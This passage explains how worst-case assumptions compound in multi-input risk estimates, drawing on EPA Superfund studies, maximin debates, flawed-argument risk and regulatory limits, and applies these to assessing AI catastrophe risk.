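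The main argument against worst-case inputs is that multiplying them produces an extreme result with a degree of caution that nobody chose. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, defines this effect as the gap between the percentile used for each input and the percentile of the resulting risk estimate. The gap depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen.

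When n independent lognormal inputs have equal spread, the standard deviation of the product's logarithm grows only as √n. Setting every input at its 95th percentile therefore puts the estimate 1.645 × √n standard deviations above the product's median on a log scale.

*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two ways of expressing the result, as the percentile at which the estimate falls and as the ratio of the estimate to the value at the analyst's target percentile. The table gives both for inputs like those in the risk example, whose 90% ranges run from half the median to twice the median.

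| Inputs set at their 95th percentiles | Percentile of the product | Ratio to the product's own 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99th | 1.5 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 6.8 |
| 10 | 99.99999th | 114 |

An analyst who wants the 95th percentile of a product of five such inputs should set each one at about its 77th percentile.

Compounding isn't always this severe. Cullen also examined five published simulations and found dramatic compounding in some cases and much less in others. Critics have argued that combining two 95th-percentile inputs gives a result above the 99th percentile, and that combining three gives one above the 99.9th. EPA replies that this reasoning requires the inputs to be equally variable, which is rare in practice.

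When one input is much more uncertain than the others, caution about that input matters far more than caution about the rest. Suppose one input has a 90% range that spans a factor of 1,000, and four others vary by only about 25% either way. Setting all five at their 95th percentiles gives the 98th percentile of the product, compared with the 99.99th if all five were equally uncertain. Leaving the widest input at its median and setting the other four at their 95th percentiles gives only the 66th.

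Correlation between the inputs also weakens the objection that a worst-case bound is absurdly cautious, and if the inputs are perfectly correlated, the caution doesn't compound at all. Anyone who makes this objection is therefore assuming some independence, and should have to defend that assumption just as a forecaster who gives a narrow range would.

Much of the evidence comes from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. EPA aimed for a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, which no more than 5% to 10% of the exposed population should exceed. Burmaster and Harris argue in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that the agency's guidance compounds cautious assumptions, so clean-ups protect people far more than that goal requires.

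*Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) compared EPA's cautious inputs with mean inputs at 141 sites. The cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high. With mean inputs, clean-up would have become discretionary at more than 40% of the sites that required it.

The size of that gap bears on a dispute about how cautious EPA is. The agency cites a 1994 review by the National Research Council, which found little evidence that EPA's estimates were markedly higher than a 95th or 99th percentile. But in any lognormal distribution, the 95th percentile is at most 3.9 times the mean and the 99th is at most 15 times, so an estimate 27 times the mean must be above the 99th percentile. For Superfund, this comparison favours the critics, although it treats 27 as typical of a single site and assumes independent inputs, since otherwise multiplying their means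 doesn't give the mean risk.

Acting on worst-case bounds can be expensive. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) quotes Stephen Breyer's account of a New Hampshire dump where one company fought an order to spend $9.3 million on the last part of the clean-up. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days.

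Supporters of caution reasonably argue, in an appendix to a 1994 review published by the National Academies, that any single figure chosen from an uncertain range may be wrong, and that it is prudent to prefer overestimates. This justifies a cautious final figure, but not letting the degree of caution depend on the number of inputs in the chain. Viscusi and Hamilton also complain that EPA doesn't say how cautious its estimates are.

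### Ranking by the worst case

Uneven caution can also put risks in the wrong order. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, calculate that if assessors double the expected value of each of five independent factors, they overstate the expected risk by a factor of 32. Suppose one hazard will cause 1 death on average and another will cause 5. If assessors double five factors for the first hazard and two for the second, they will report 32 deaths and 20, and an agency that relies on those figures will deal with the smaller hazard first. An AI developer who uses cautious inputs to compare a long attack chain with a short one can make the same mistake.

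A cautious estimate for a single hazard protects people from that hazard. But the National Academies point out that if politics limits total spending on risk reduction, the combined effect of all the decisions is what matters. Money spent on an exaggerated risk then can't be spent on a larger one.

Reporting both ends of the range doesn't help much when the range is wide. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis that tried only two values for each of three factors and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. A range that wide overlaps the range for almost any other chemical.

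Overlapping bounds can hide an improvement that is certain. Suppose a new defence halves the chance of one step in the risk example. The interval for the product was 0.00001 to 0.01024 and becomes 0.000005 to 0.00512. Almost all of the new interval lies inside the old one, although the defence halves the risk whatever the true probabilities are. The comparison has to use the same values of the shared inputs in both cases, which means computing the ratio of the two risks directly.

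Some people would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule known as maximin. The economist John Harsanyi argued against it in 1975 with the example of a person who has a tedious job in New York and is offered a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly there to take it. Because the plane might crash, a person following maximin would stay in New York, however small the chance. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street either.

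The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by restricting the rule to cases that meet three conditions he took from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept. He adds that the threats must be realistic. Harsanyi's traveller knows that crashes are rare and wants the better job, so the restricted rule doesn't apply.

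This answers Harsanyi, but it means that maximin rarely applies to the largest AI decisions. People who expect AI to cure major diseases care a great deal about the gains, and they don't consider going without AI an acceptable guaranteed outcome. The conditions for using maximin fit smaller decisions better. A developer's decision about whether to make a product slightly more convenient by removing a safeguard against biological weapons may well meet all of them.

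### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every bound assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given a sound argument. The full risk is

risk = chance argument is sound × risk if sound + chance argument is flawed × risk if flawed

Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in a million, there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and the risk would then be 1%. The total is

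0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If better data lowered the model's own figure to 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000.

The risk if the argument is flawed is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Its worst-case value is 1, which would make the total about 1%. An analyst who uses worst-case values throughout can therefore never report a risk below the chance that the argument is flawed.

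Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals give, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They sort the errors into failures of theory, model and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of the model. The bomb's designers left out the reactions of one form of lithium and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, so even the top of their range would not have been cautious enough.

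Calculation errors can be simple. EPA's staff paper describes 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. It gives the mean as 1.947 parts per million, but the correct figure is 19.47.

Particle physics provides the clearest test case, because some people feared that colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk from one such scenario below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed, far more than the risk it was meant to bound. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected bound was even lower,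 at 1 in a trillion per year, so correcting a flawed argument doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

Some claimed probabilities are far lower than any argument could support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The chance that the analysis contains an error is dozens of orders of magnitude larger.

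More cautious inputs can't fix a flawed argument, but a second argument can help. Suppose two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, would limit the risk to 1 in a million. If their flaws are independent, there is a 0.01% chance that both are flawed, and adding the second argument lowers the total risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500,000. If one argument has a 10% chance of being flawed when the other is, perhaps because the same team wrote both, the total risk is about 1 in 90,000. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and a separate team to argue that the risk is real.

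Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a similar worry about AI, that a large enough imagined disaster could justify any restriction, by arguing that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny.

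### What regulators compare with their limits

Regulators differ in which summary of an uncertain risk they compare with a limit. For pesticides in food, EPA generally raises no concern if the simulated 99.9th percentile of short-term exposure is within the limit, and otherwise carries out a sensitivity analysis. EPA's staff paper says the agency may use a percentile as low as the 70th or 80th for farm workers and others exposed at work if the data clearly overstate exposure. Cautious data can make up for a less cautious percentile, and vice versa, provided that someone keeps track of both.

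To show that emergency cooling will keep the fuel's metal casing below 2,200 °F, the operator of a US nuclear plant may use either a prescribed set of cautious assumptions or a realistic model that includes its uncertainty. If the operator uses a realistic model, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for about a 95% probability that the casing will stay below the limit. For the overall frequency of core damage, the Commission compares the mean with its guidelines.

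A mean can be more cautious than an upper percentile. In EPA's soil samples, the mean is 19.47 parts per million, while the 95th percentile is 1. In a lognormal distribution, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile once the 90% range extends more than a factor of about 220 either side of the median. Estimates of rare AI catastrophes can easily be that uncertain, and a limit on the 95th percentile would then be weaker than the same limit on the mean.

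Aviation has one of the strictest limits. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. By the flawed-argument formula, if a mistaken safety analysis would leave a risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the chance of such a mistake must be below 1 in 10,000. Manufacturers can draw on a long record of similar aircraft, but a new AI system may have abilities that no earlier system had.

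Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, tests may have failed to reveal a model's full abilities, or users may find ways around its protections. The code doesn't specify the margin's size, so a developer could use a high percentile, a worst-case bound or a fixed multiple of the best estimate. The fixed multiple is the easiest for outsiders to check, because its size is visible and doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

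A margin also has to be measured from a limit. Murray and colleagues point out that leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, not for the harm that may result. A developer could therefore calculate a valid upper bound on yearly damage and still have no agreed figure to compare it with.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators set those figures and that independent experts audit the developers' models. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They want AI regulation to do the same, but nobody can yet derive such guarantees from the inner workings of current AI systems. Until research changes that, the firmest limits will be imposed from outside, such as the balance of the agents' prepaid accounts.
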